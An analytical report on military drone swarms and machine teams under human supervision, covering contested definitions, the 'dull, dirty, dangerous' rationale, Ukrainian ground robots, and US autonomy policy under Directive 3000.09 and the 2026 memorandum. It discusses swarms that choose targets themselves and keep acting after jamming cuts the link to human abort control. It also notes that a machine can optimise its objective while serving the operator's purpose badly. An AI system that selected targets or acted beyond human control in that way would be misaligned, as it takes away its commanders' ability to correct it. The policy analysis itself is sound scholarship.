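# Military Swarms and Machine-Machine Teams under Human Supervision: Doctrine, Assumptions and Accountability

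## What are machine teams, swarms and human supervision?

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed machines, usually drones, that a person commands as one unit and that work out among themselves where each one goes and what it does. Armed forces in the United States, Britain, Australia and elsewhere want swarms mainly because remote control requires so many operators. *GURU* (2026), a technical paper on automating engineering and operations, gives at least one operator per vehicle as the baseline for American military drones, so two hundred drones would need at least two hundred operators. A supervised swarm would let one person set a task for all of them. It would also give the machines decisions that soldiers used to make, possibly including what to attack, and somebody would still have to answer for the result.

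The vocabulary is unsettled. INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, warns that imprecise terms can obscure whether an operator, an automated process or an autonomous system made a decision, which makes accountability hard to establish.

### Four arrangements that look alike from the ground

The simplest arrangement is one operator steering one drone. This removes the risk to a pilot, but it also takes the operator out of the fight. In *The Marine Corps is developing land-borne battlefield robots with flying drone sidekicks*, Furness reported that Colonel Jim Jenkins of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory complained that Marines absorbed in a robot's position neglect their own, so a second Marine has to guard them. "We haven't improved our manpower situation," Jenkins said, adding that the robot sometimes made it worse.

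One operator can also launch many drones at once if someone has programmed their paths beforehand. In aerial light shows, for example, hundreds of drones draw a figure in the sky by following a script. They don't coordinate with one another in flight, so they can't adapt if wind or an enemy disrupts the plan.

A leader-follower group reacts a little more. The operator directs one machine, and the others hold their positions relative to it or copy what it does. "Loyal wingmen" are similar. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes them as a handful of fairly cheap uncrewed aircraft whose tasks a pilot controls from a crewed one. They fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. Whether they cooperate with each other depends on their software. The weakness of any leader-follower group is the leader, because if an enemy destroys it, the others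 have no direction unless one of them can take over.

The members of a self-coordinating swarm divide a task among themselves and divide it again when something changes. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, gives the example of several drones mapping a large area, each covering its own segment. If one fails, the map has a gap unless the surviving drones can redistribute the work and cover the missing segment as well as their own. Groups with and without this ability look the same until a drone fails, so the loss of a drone is a fair first test of anything a manufacturer calls a swarm.

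### The strict definition and the loose ones

Bates and Quick (2025) apply a very strict test of this kind in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks. They write that a genuine swarm is "singular, not plural". It adapts as a whole, at machine speed, and survives losses because it doesn't depend on any single member or central controller. Light shows, leader-follower teams and a hundred drones under one operator all fail this test. After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick had seen no true drone swarm anywhere.

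They illustrate the point with a battle between two forces of 500 drones. One operator runs the whole Blue force through scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones assess the situation jointly and assign themselves targets one to one, so that none wastes ammunition on a target another has already taken. Unlike Blue, Red can reassign targets when the situation shifts. Blue's central control is also a single point of failure.

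On this account, an architecture familiar to engineers of large data centres makes Red possible. Each machine keeps a copy of a common picture of the battle. The machines synchronise their copies at intervals over short-range radio and decide jointly what to do next, using a method that works even when some machines are out of action and some messages never arrive. Better artificial intelligence in each drone does not produce this coordination, because even clever drones cannot act as a unit if their copies show the enemy in different places.

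That argument is persuasive as engineering, though both authors have commercial interests in the field. Bates runs a start-up that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, and Quick founded a services firm and has long worked in the same field. Their finding that no swarm exists also depends a good deal on how strictly they define one. A group that reallocates its own tasks after losses but relies on a ground computer for part of its planning would fail their test, yet it would give a commander most of what they want from a swarm. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) concludes more mildly that swarming weapons are not yet a fully mature class of technology.

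Official usage is far looser. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a short explainer from the auditing arm of the US Congress, applies the term to groups of three to thousands of drones that perform missions cooperatively with limited need for human attention. It counts light shows as simple swarms. GAO also sorts swarms by sophistication. At the lowest level, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, human operators control the vehicles individually, which is the first of the four arrangements repeated for each vehicle.

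The US Army asked industry for something in between. Its rapid-capabilities office described three or more aircraft performing tasks cooperatively and "in a decentralized manner", with limited or no control from a human operator, in a request reproduced in DroneXL's *Pentagon explores deployment of autonomous offensive drone swarms* (2021). The word "decentralized" excludes the light show. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from NATO's air power centre, JAPCC, reports that the alliance had no official definition of a swarm in July 2022. NATO's drone specialists had begun drafting one but ran into difficulty because each community had its own idea of a swarm, and a definition built for aircraft might not suit ships or ground vehicles. DSIAC, an information service of the US Defense Department, likewise says the term is debated within the department.

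Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises "AI-enabled swarms", but RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that people invoke swarming with little understanding of what is possible today.

The definition at the start of this section falls between the extremes. Under it, a group of machines is a swarm only if a person commands it as one unit and the machines coordinate among themselves. The definition does not cover how well the group adapts, which has to be measured in trials.

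### Machine teams, and where the phrase came from

Machine-machine teaming is a wider category than swarming. In a machine team, two or more uncrewed systems exchange information and adjust their actions to each other without a person relaying between them. The machines can be of quite different kinds, whereas the Australian article reserves "swarm" for groups of one type. For example, if a ground robot launches a small drone to see over a wall and then changes course because of what the drone found, the two are a machine team but hardly a swarm.

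In human-machine teaming, people and machines work on one task and depend on each other. Nurkin and Siegel break it into four elements: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces between them. They also want the term to cover software with no physical body, such as programs that pick out objects in surveillance footage. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* cautions that the human and machine in a team do not strictly share a goal, though people often speak as if they do. The operator has a largely qualitative purpose, while the machine has a mathematical function to optimise. Designers try to align the function with the purpose, but a machine can optimise its function very well and still serve the operator's purpose badly.

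The phrase "machine-machine combat teaming" derives from the language of the US Third Offset Strategy. In September 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, told an audience in London that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", as Defense News (2015) reported. The strategy aimed to offset rivals' growing military strength with technology, as the United States had done earlier with nuclear weapons and then with precision weapons. It was based on the premise that advances in AI and autonomy would open a new era of such teaming, as Work said the following spring in remarks carried by DSIAC's *DOD’s Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

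According to European Security's *Deputy Secretary*, Work listed five areas of effort: learning systems that find patterns in large bodies of data, machine help with decisions, aids such as exoskeletons and wearable electronics, human-machine combat teaming, and network-enabled autonomous weapons. He used the fourth term to mean crewed and uncrewed systems working together. None of the areas was specifically about machines cooperating with machines, though the fifth comes close. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, was still using the term "human-machine combat teaming" five years later in a draft concept for the joint force.

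The other predecessor is a Marine Corps research programme called Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration, or UTACC. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration concept of operations* (Rice, Keim and Chhabra, 2015) set out the programme's first operating concept and called the idea "collaborative autonomy". The aim was to relieve Marines of some of the large volume of information that new equipment brings. According to a U.S. Marine Corps caption, the system patrolled a simulated town indoors at Quantico in April 2016, as a team of air and ground robots gathering intelligence for a squad. Jenkins explained that in one early test the ground vehicle launched the air vehicle "to fill in gaps in its sensor picture".

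Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, quote the programme's statement of work, which called for robots to perform all the duties of at least one member of an armed four-man fire team. They were to work under a decentralised manager that would let uncrewed systems cooperate across air and ground. If any one entity was lost, the others were to be able to continue the mission, an idea that Bates and Quick also put forward most of a decade later.

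The exact phrase "machine-machine combat teaming" has no clear author. Wilcox and Chenoweth call UTACC a "human-machine teaming construct", and Jenkins used "multidimensional uncrewed system teaming". In 2023, Nurkin and Siegel used "machine-machine teaming" as though readers already knew it, in a sentence about future fighter programmes. Most likely, writers changed one word of Work's phrase once drones began to communicate with each other, but that is a guess based on how similar the phrases are. Citing "machine-machine combat teaming" as Third Offset policy would be a mistake.

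### What the supervisor does and what the machines decide

Human supervision means that a person sets the task and its limits, watches the group and can stop it, but does not steer each machine. A delegated task is one assigned on these terms, with the machines choosing the steps. This resembles mission command, the military doctrine by which a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to choose how to reach it. *GURU* describes a division of labour in which the human no longer pilots continuously but sets intent and constraints, handles exceptions and gives authorisation, while the aircraft handle anything too urgent to wait for the human.

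According to *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), an operator can influence a swarm directly, by choosing its algorithm or taking control of a few leaders, or indirectly, by changing the distance the robots keep from one another or placing virtual markers that attract or repel them. The operator changes a condition rather than flying the robots, and the group's behaviour shifts in response, sometimes in ways that are hard to foresee. Wilcox and Chenoweth, drawing on the engineer Matthew Johnson, name three properties that make such a relationship workable: each party can see what the other is doing, can predict it well enough to rely on it, and can redirect it.

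The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a person supervises a machine's use of force. A person in the loop must approve each use of force, whereas a machine with a person on the loop proceeds unless that person stops it. Some writers also use "in the loop" for a person who can only override the machine. If jamming cuts the radio link, an in-the-loop weapon waits, while an on-the-loop weapon carries on unless its designers made it stop when contact fails. Bates and Quick admire their Red swarm partly because it keeps its common picture while the enemy jams its links to headquarters, but nobody at headquarters can call it off during that time.

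Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control, because that person can approve a strike without the time or information to question it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of human-swarm teaming in crisis management, concludes that meaningful control also depends on surrounding conditions. One such condition is the number of machines per person, which is why engineers try to measure fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively.

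"Autonomous" causes as much confusion as "swarm", since a machine can be autonomous in some tasks while remaining under human control in others. The most ordinary kind is autonomy in movement. GovCIO Media's *Under Pentagon’s Plans, There’s An ‘AI’ in Team* describes a Huey helicopter that collected supplies at the command of a Marine with a tablet, chose its own route and changed it in flight as conditions changed. The mapping drones also have autonomy in dividing work, because they reassign a lost drone's segment. A third kind is autonomy in using force. Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Jenkins was keen on the first two kinds but hesitated over the third, asking, "At what point am I going to trust a machine to pull the trigger?"

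A swarm needs autonomy in moving and in dividing work, but not in using force. The drones could find a column of tanks, agree which drone will take which tank, and wait for a person's approval. But when the work consists of targets, autonomy in dividing it overlaps with autonomy in using force. Red's one-to-one assignment both divides the work and selects targets. An officer who lets a swarm "allocate its own tasks" may therefore be letting it select targets too.

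According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should now include the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

### The rules of attack

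International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs an attack by a swarm as it governs any other. Three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only against the latter.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
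- **Precautions:** those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

These duties fall on people and on the states they serve, and under command responsibility a superior can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Much of the difficulty with a supervised swarm is timing. A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage using the facts available at launch, but the swarm may reassign its targets twenty minutes later in a street that has since filled with people. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack still applies, so somebody has to be able to notice the change and get an order to the machines in time.

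## Why send machines on dull, dangerous or contaminated tasks?

Armed forces usually defend military robots by pointing to work that people do badly or at great risk, commonly called "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. Dull tasks, such as watching a border all night, last longer than people can stay attentive. Dirty tasks expose people to radiation, chemicals or disease, and dangerous ones expose them to enemy fire or explosives. This argument is much older than drone swarms and isn't specific to them.

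### Where the phrase comes from

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar et al., 2026) traced the phrase in its title through 919 robotics papers published between 1980 and 2024. Use of the phrase grew from 1981, and grew faster from 2008. Only 25 of the papers defined any of the three words, and only 80 named a job that fitted them, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. The few authors who defined each word separately mostly had military tasks in mind. Japanese has a similar phrase for unpleasant work, "3K" (dirty, dangerous and demanding), but the resemblance doesn't prove that one phrase came from the other.

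The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) described "dull, dirty and dangerous" as a common way to categorise missions and gave an example of each kind. One hovering sentry drone could cover the ground of ten or more human sentries. Drones could reconnoitre areas contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as American pilots had done in the late 1940s while exposed to life-threatening radiation. Armed drones could attack enemy air defences in place of crewed aircraft. The planners didn't promise cheaper aircraft, because serious comparisons showed little difference in purchase cost.

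Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A person who did the task would probably suffer harm or exhaustion.
2. A machine can do the task well enough.
3. The force can accept the loss of the machine.

The conclusion is that the force should send the machine. This conclusion also relies on a moral view that few people dispute, that commanders shouldn't sacrifice soldiers' lives to save equipment. The premises are more open to dispute, and hold much better for some tasks than for others.

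### Contaminated ground

After a chemical attack, someone has to find out what the substance is, how concentrated it is and where the contamination ends. Until then a commander can't safely choose routes or decide who needs protective equipment. Defence Blog's *Teledyne FLIR wins $11.2M to build CBRN sensor drone kits* (2026) describes the traditional method, in which soldiers in sealed suits and respirators walk in and take readings. The suits tire them, and nerve agents such as VX can kill within minutes of touching the skin.

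The US Army is pursuing two kinds of machine for this work under a programme that mounts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) sensors on robots. The simpler is a single drone that flies a search pattern and sends its readings to an operator outside the hazard. In June 2026 the Army ordered more than 45 such kits from Teledyne FLIR Defense for $11.2 million, or less than $250,000 each, so it can easily accept losing one.

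The more ambitious kind is a team of machines. Draper, an engineering company in Massachusetts, has a contract worth $26 million over 36 months if the government takes up every option. The base contract covers two teams, each with two drones and a ground robot. The machines are to divide and prioritise tasks among themselves, map the area together, avoid collisions and keep working where GPS is unavailable or an enemy is faking its signals. Draper expects the operator to have little to do, though a person will be able to override the machines' decisions, redirect them or abort the mission. The company was to deliver mature prototypes for government testing in 2026.

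Even the supplier, Draper, has not kept to one term. *Remote CBRN Detection Using Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Simpson, 2024) follows Draper's announcement almost word for word but has "swarm" where the company's page now has "collaborative operations". The more practical question is what a team adds to one good drone. In Defense Advancement's *New Drone Capabilities Improve Situational Awareness & Threat Detection for Soldiers*, Draper's programme manager, Won Kim, said customers were asking how smart a small drone must be to find and map these hazards without a remote operator. The June order suggests that a single semi-autonomous drone is already capable enough to be worth buying.

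### Mines

Clearing a minefield means removing its mines, while breaching it means opening a lane through it, often under fire. *Роботи замість піхоти* ("Robots instead of infantry") (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps used ground robots to clear mines during Operation Vivaldi, its 2026 counter-offensive in the east. Ukraine's monthly mission totals cover supply and evacuation, so they don't measure how well this clearing went.

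Clearing mines is dangerous for a person, and an army can replace a robot that drives over a mine. But the robot has to be thorough as well as expendable, because soldiers may walk onto a mine it missed, thinking the ground is safe. Its failure can therefore do more harm than that of a supply robot, which leaves a crate undelivered. In a breach under fire, commanders may accept a less thorough job, since the alternative is to keep their troops waiting in front of the minefield.

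### Supply and evacuation in Ukraine

Ground robots have had their largest test in Ukraine, where small Russian attack drones have made the zone near the front so deadly that ordinary vehicles can no longer carry supplies or collect casualties there. Ukraine's robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). They carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, and Ukraine contracted for more than 22,000 of them in the first part of the year, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) that "the more tasks robots perform, the more military lives can be saved."

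The totals show that robots can do the job, but not how often they fail. A unit that lost two robots for every delivery would still add to the monthly figure. Units also earn points to spend on equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have a reason to overstate their successes. Artan, a Ukrainian special operations unit, reported that its robots rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. But London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) points out that Artan didn't disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made.

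The third premise, that losing a machine is acceptable, also does not hold for evacuation when the machine is carrying a wounded soldier. This may help explain why robots still carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations (UA.News, *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, 2026).

Whether an army can accept losing a robot on a supply run depends on how many it has left. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) claimed more than 500 Russian ground robots destroyed or knocked out in August alone. By late November, the ministry's claim for the year had passed 4,000. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) also gives the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022, so the two bodies must be counting different things. The ministry has an interest in a high number,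 though Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports that specialists checked a video of each hit. The ministry also claims that these losses push Russia back to supplying its troops with armoured vehicles or on foot. If so, an army can accept losing a robot only while it has another to send, because soldiers go back to the dangerous task when the robots run out.

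A lost machine can also hurt people uninvolved in the mission. Defence Blog reports that Russian jamming cut off a Ukrainian naval drone, which drifted into Romanian waters and exploded in the port of Constanța.

### Long watch duty

The Pentagon's claim that one drone could replace ten sentries was an illustration and did not come from a trial. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* repeated the claim but added that the drone would carry "automated cuing algorithms", software that alerts someone when the sensors pick up something of interest.

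Putting a camera on a drone gets the sentry out of the cold, but someone still has to watch the picture, so the boredom moves to a control room. One definition collected by Nakajima and colleagues, from 2003, describes dull roles as those in which an aircrew loses concentration after hours on watch. Another, from 2017, includes a warning that a surveillance drone without continuous control or sophisticated autonomy may miss a high-priority opportunity. Watch duty is thus the task for which the argument leads most directly to autonomy, but the argument supports autonomy in noticing things, which a single camera can have without any teammates.

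U.S. Army engineers described swarms for "time-consuming or dangerous tasks", including continuous patrols of an area or route (U.S. Army, 2019). They were moving from steering robots remotely to commanding them.

### When remote control is not enough

Except for watch duty, remote control satisfies all three premises. An operator in a bunker can steer a supply robot by video without being exposed on the road, and the army can accept losing the robot. In such cases, the premises give no reason to let the robot make decisions or to have several robots cooperate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Swarm Control Technology*, an account of a demonstration in which one operator ran six small vehicles from a laptop, lists two separate gains. Robots reduce the risk to people, and planning for a whole squad of them makes one operator more effective, which has to be argued from different premises.

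Perhaps the most obvious problem is that radio links fail. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a Ukrainian report on a robot assault, identifies jamming as the main obstacle to larger robot assaults and adds that hills and vegetation make the problem worse for ground robots. A fibre-optic control cable avoids jamming but snags on trees and breaks, according to 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026). Ukraine is responding by putting several control systems on each robot, so that another can take over when one fails. If every link fails, the robot has to finish the journey or return by itself.

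Soldiers from a Ukrainian National Guard regiment scanned a route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it, UA.News reports. A robot then drove nearly 20 kilometres along the route without an operator, using cameras and sensors to detect obstacles. This autonomy in movement is useful, but it involved only one machine on a route that people had already measured. Unreliable links are a poor argument for swarms, because the machines in a swarm need links to one another. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the networks between drones are hard to scale up.

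A shortage of operators is a better argument. According to the same article, even the smallest drone can need a crew of as many as six people, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Ukraine is short of tens of thousands of trained infantry, according to Axe, so it has good reason to want one person directing several machines. But the crew maintains the drone as well as controlling it. Coordination software can take over the steering, but people still have to charge batteries, mend rotors and load supplies. The software therefore reduces the number of people needed by less than the ratio of drones to pilots suggests, even before accounting for any limit on how many machines one person can supervise.

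Covering a large area takes many drones, but they don't necessarily need to cooperate, since each could follow its own fixed strip without communicating with the others. Cooperation becomes worthwhile when the plan has to change in flight, for example when one drone finds the edge of a chemical cloud and the others should converge on it. Draper aims to support this with software that uses sensor readings to decide where the machines should go next.

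The best evidence that machines need to act together at speed comes from combat. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that a system called Pasika had helped to stop massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. Pasika's drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator, who identifies the targets, tells them to strike. An assault requires decisions within seconds, but a survey of contaminated ground seldom does. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for armed tasks, and it gives less support to a defence of swarms based on chemical spills and supply runs.

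### Does safety for one's own side make war easier?

Governments hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers may die. Critics of military robots argue that governments will fight more readily without this risk, and that people elsewhere will suffer as a result.

Some defence planners accept the mechanism and see it as a benefit. RUSI's policy guide *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* recommends that Britain and the United States use human–machine teams to show that they can "decrease the military, economic and political cost of war" for themselves and raise it for their adversaries. In 2001, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense similarly linked uncrewed aircraft to "a climate more demanding of lossless engagement".

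Defenders can reply that a state has no right to expose soldiers to avoidable danger to restrain its politicians. That is right, and the opposite view would also count against body armour. But it concerns what a state owes its soldiers once it has decided to fight, and the critics are worried about the decision itself. RUSI's case rests on deterrence, because a rival may be less willing to start a war if Western forces can fight at lower cost. This argument works for a country that only wants to defend itself, but an aggressor can buy the same machines.

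Russia invaded Ukraine, so robots did not make it easier for Ukraine to choose war. Yet robots that spare Russian drivers also help Russia keep the invasion supplied. The objection therefore has most force against states that can choose whether to fight, and it applies to unarmed robots as well as armed ones. RUSI also recommends uncrewed supply for expeditionary forces, which would reduce the loss of life in operations abroad. Artan's commander told London Loves Business that robotic supply "frees up capabilities and forces for active operations and offensive actions." The size of the effect remains hard to establish, since nobody can observe the wars that a government would have avoided without robots.

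### From carrying supplies to carrying weapons

Another objection is that machines bought for support work end up armed. The Predator drone is the classic case. Its designation changed from RQ-1 in the 2001 roadmap, where R stood for reconnaissance, to MQ-1 in the 2002 edition, where M stood for multi-role. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also added goals for arming drones to the 2002 edition. Three years later, Rhem wrote in *Unmanned aircraft capabilities expanding in war on terrorism* that aircraft "once used only for remote reconnaissance" now had strike capabilities.

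The step from carrying supplies to attacking is even shorter for ground robots. In May 2026, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian brigade used a robot to deliver 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter. Ordinary supply loads weigh up to 300 kilograms, so a robot that can deliver supplies can deliver explosives instead. That autumn, Russian channels described an attack by 28 armed ground robots near Lyman, though Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command.

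"Drift" is arguably the wrong word for the arming of these machines, because someone decides to arm each one, and that person can be stopped. The Kyiv Independent notes that most ground-robot missions in Ukraine are still simple supply runs. The 2001 roadmap also included attacks on air defences among its dangerous tasks, so armed drones were not a later addition to the argument.

That last point helps the critics more than the defenders, however, because it means that "dull, dirty and dangerous" never distinguished support from attack. One 2015 definition in the collection by Nakajima and colleagues explains "dangerous" as a reason to automate some actions so that a force can deal with several targets quickly, which concerns the speed of shooting rather than the danger to the soldier. The three premises cover only one's own soldiers and equipment. That is enough to justify a machine that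 carries water, but justifying an armed one also requires a premise about the people it may kill.

### Why arming one machine changes the legal question

In international humanitarian law, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. A drone that samples the air for nerve agent commits no violence. A Draper team can choose its own route and divide up the search without anyone asking whether a target is lawful, because it has no target. Its mistakes could still be terrible, since soldiers may walk in without suits if it reports that contaminated ground is clean. But such a mistake raises questions of testing and safety, much as a faulty gas detector would.

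Even an unarmed drone raises legal questions. The Army's new contamination kits include a drone that infantry units already use for targeting as well as reconnaissance, according to Defence Blog. If such a drone spots a vehicle and passes the position to a gun crew, the rules of attack apply to the people who order and carry out the strike, and those people have a moment to verify the target.

Suppose instead that the ground robot in a Draper team carried a grenade launcher and could fire it without waiting for approval. That moment might disappear. A drone's sensor reading would become the evidence that the target was military, and dividing up the work could include choosing targets. A sensor error could kill a civilian instead of putting a false mark on a map.

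An operator on the loop who is slow to press the abort button during a survey loses only some time and perhaps a drone. If the team included a weapon, the same delay could kill someone. The designers could require a person's approval before the weapon fires, but they would have to add that step because a survey never needed it.

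## What do military doctrines assume about supervised swarms?

American policy does not always require a person to approve each shot an armed robot fires. The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The version that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

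The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the phrase was still not explained. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. This is fair, since a ship's crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each interception, while soldiers watching a road often do. But the standard is so flexible that it is hard to show that any weapon fails it. An officer who thinks that one person can't exercise enough judgment over two hundred drones has no threshold to cite.

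### How the directive sorts a swarm

The directive never mentions swarms. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. If it is also designed to let an operator stop an engagement, the directive calls it "operator-supervised", which corresponds to having a person on the loop.

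An operator may select a particular column of tanks as a target group. Drones sent against that column can then count as semi-autonomous, even if they decide among themselves which drone hits which tank. A general class of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a group, so the same drones running the same software are autonomous weapons if the order is to attack any tank of that model.

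Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. Most autonomous ones also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt, including those that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by targeting equipment rather than people. Weapons that let a swarm pick out and shoot down enemy interceptor drones could therefore need no senior review. The directive doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, and experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) read the revision as permission to build them.

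A weapon's category can thus depend as much on its orders as on its engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could drop that rule without changing the drone, although the directive bars commanders from doing so without specific approval.

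Other governments have adopted similar definitions of an autonomous weapon, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers based in Australia. The researchers add that China publicly supported a legal ban in 2018, but on criteria they consider technologically and logically implausible. If they are right, the ban would have covered few weapons that anyone is likely to build. No treaty sets a common standard. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of talks, according to *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026).

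### New orders in 2026

The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), required the directive to be updated by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy. The memorandum also orders an annual review of the directive and provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

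President Trump says the memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI after what he calls "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the revision will weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", without specifying when. The directive is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, requiring that operators be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A swarm that its operator could correct only after it had hit the wrong building might meet the memorandum's definition but not the directive's requirement.

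In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI office asked companies to bring swarms of at least four drones to a trial in June, under a project called Swarm Forge. The solicitation, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*, calls for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm while keeping it under "meaningful human command". The missions include "Find, Fix, Finish", in which the swarm finds a target, establishes where it is and destroys it. Officials wanted swarms to complete such missions autonomously from start to finish. They also admitted that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed robots, but according to DefenseScoop they did not explicitly address how the project would supply the doctrine.

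The Pentagon has since started work on a headquarters for such forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the approved mission statement, which is about building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't mention human judgment.

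### Six assumptions

These documents rest on six assumptions:

1. A commander can express intent as limits that a machine can read.
2. Machines will behave in the field as they did in tests.
3. A machine that loses its radio link will do something safe.
4. The supervisor can understand what the group is doing and intervene in time.
5. Support tasks stay separate from the use of force.
6. For every act, it is possible to name a responsible person.

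Several of these assumptions appear in the directive as requirements rather than predictions, and officials applying it properly would reject a weapon that failed to meet one. But the policy permits swarms on these conditions, so it is sound only if engineers and commanders can meet them.

Under the directive, weapons should complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". Time and area are easy to put into software, as an expiry time and a boundary on a map, but the identity of a target is harder. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If the software stored the order as "tanks inside this boundary", the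 swarm will attack any tank it finds there, including tanks that were never in the formation. If it stored the order as "these particular vehicles", the swarm must recognise each of them again, perhaps under trees. The commander may never have considered the difference. Just Security argues that the directive leaves unclear how tightly an operator must define a group. The text rules out a general class of targets, but it doesn't address what happens when a lawful group breaks up.

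The directive requires testing to show that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which in a swarm includes group behaviour that appears only when the machines interact. The Swarm Forge solicitation lists "adaptive and emergent behaviors" among the desired attributes. It also calls for the ability to change confidence thresholds during a mission, which set how high the software's confidence score must be before it labels an object a tank. Changing thresholds mid-mission doesn't contradict the directive, because testers could try many settings in advance, but it gives them much more to cover. Larger swarms also add to the work. Four drones form 6 possible pairs, while two hundred form 19,900, so a trial with the minimum number of drones is weak evidence about a large swarm. The Pentagon wants validated packages ready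 to pass to units within 90 days.

The directive requires monitoring after deployment, which could catch some of what the tests missed. Yet when the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. More worryingly, the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

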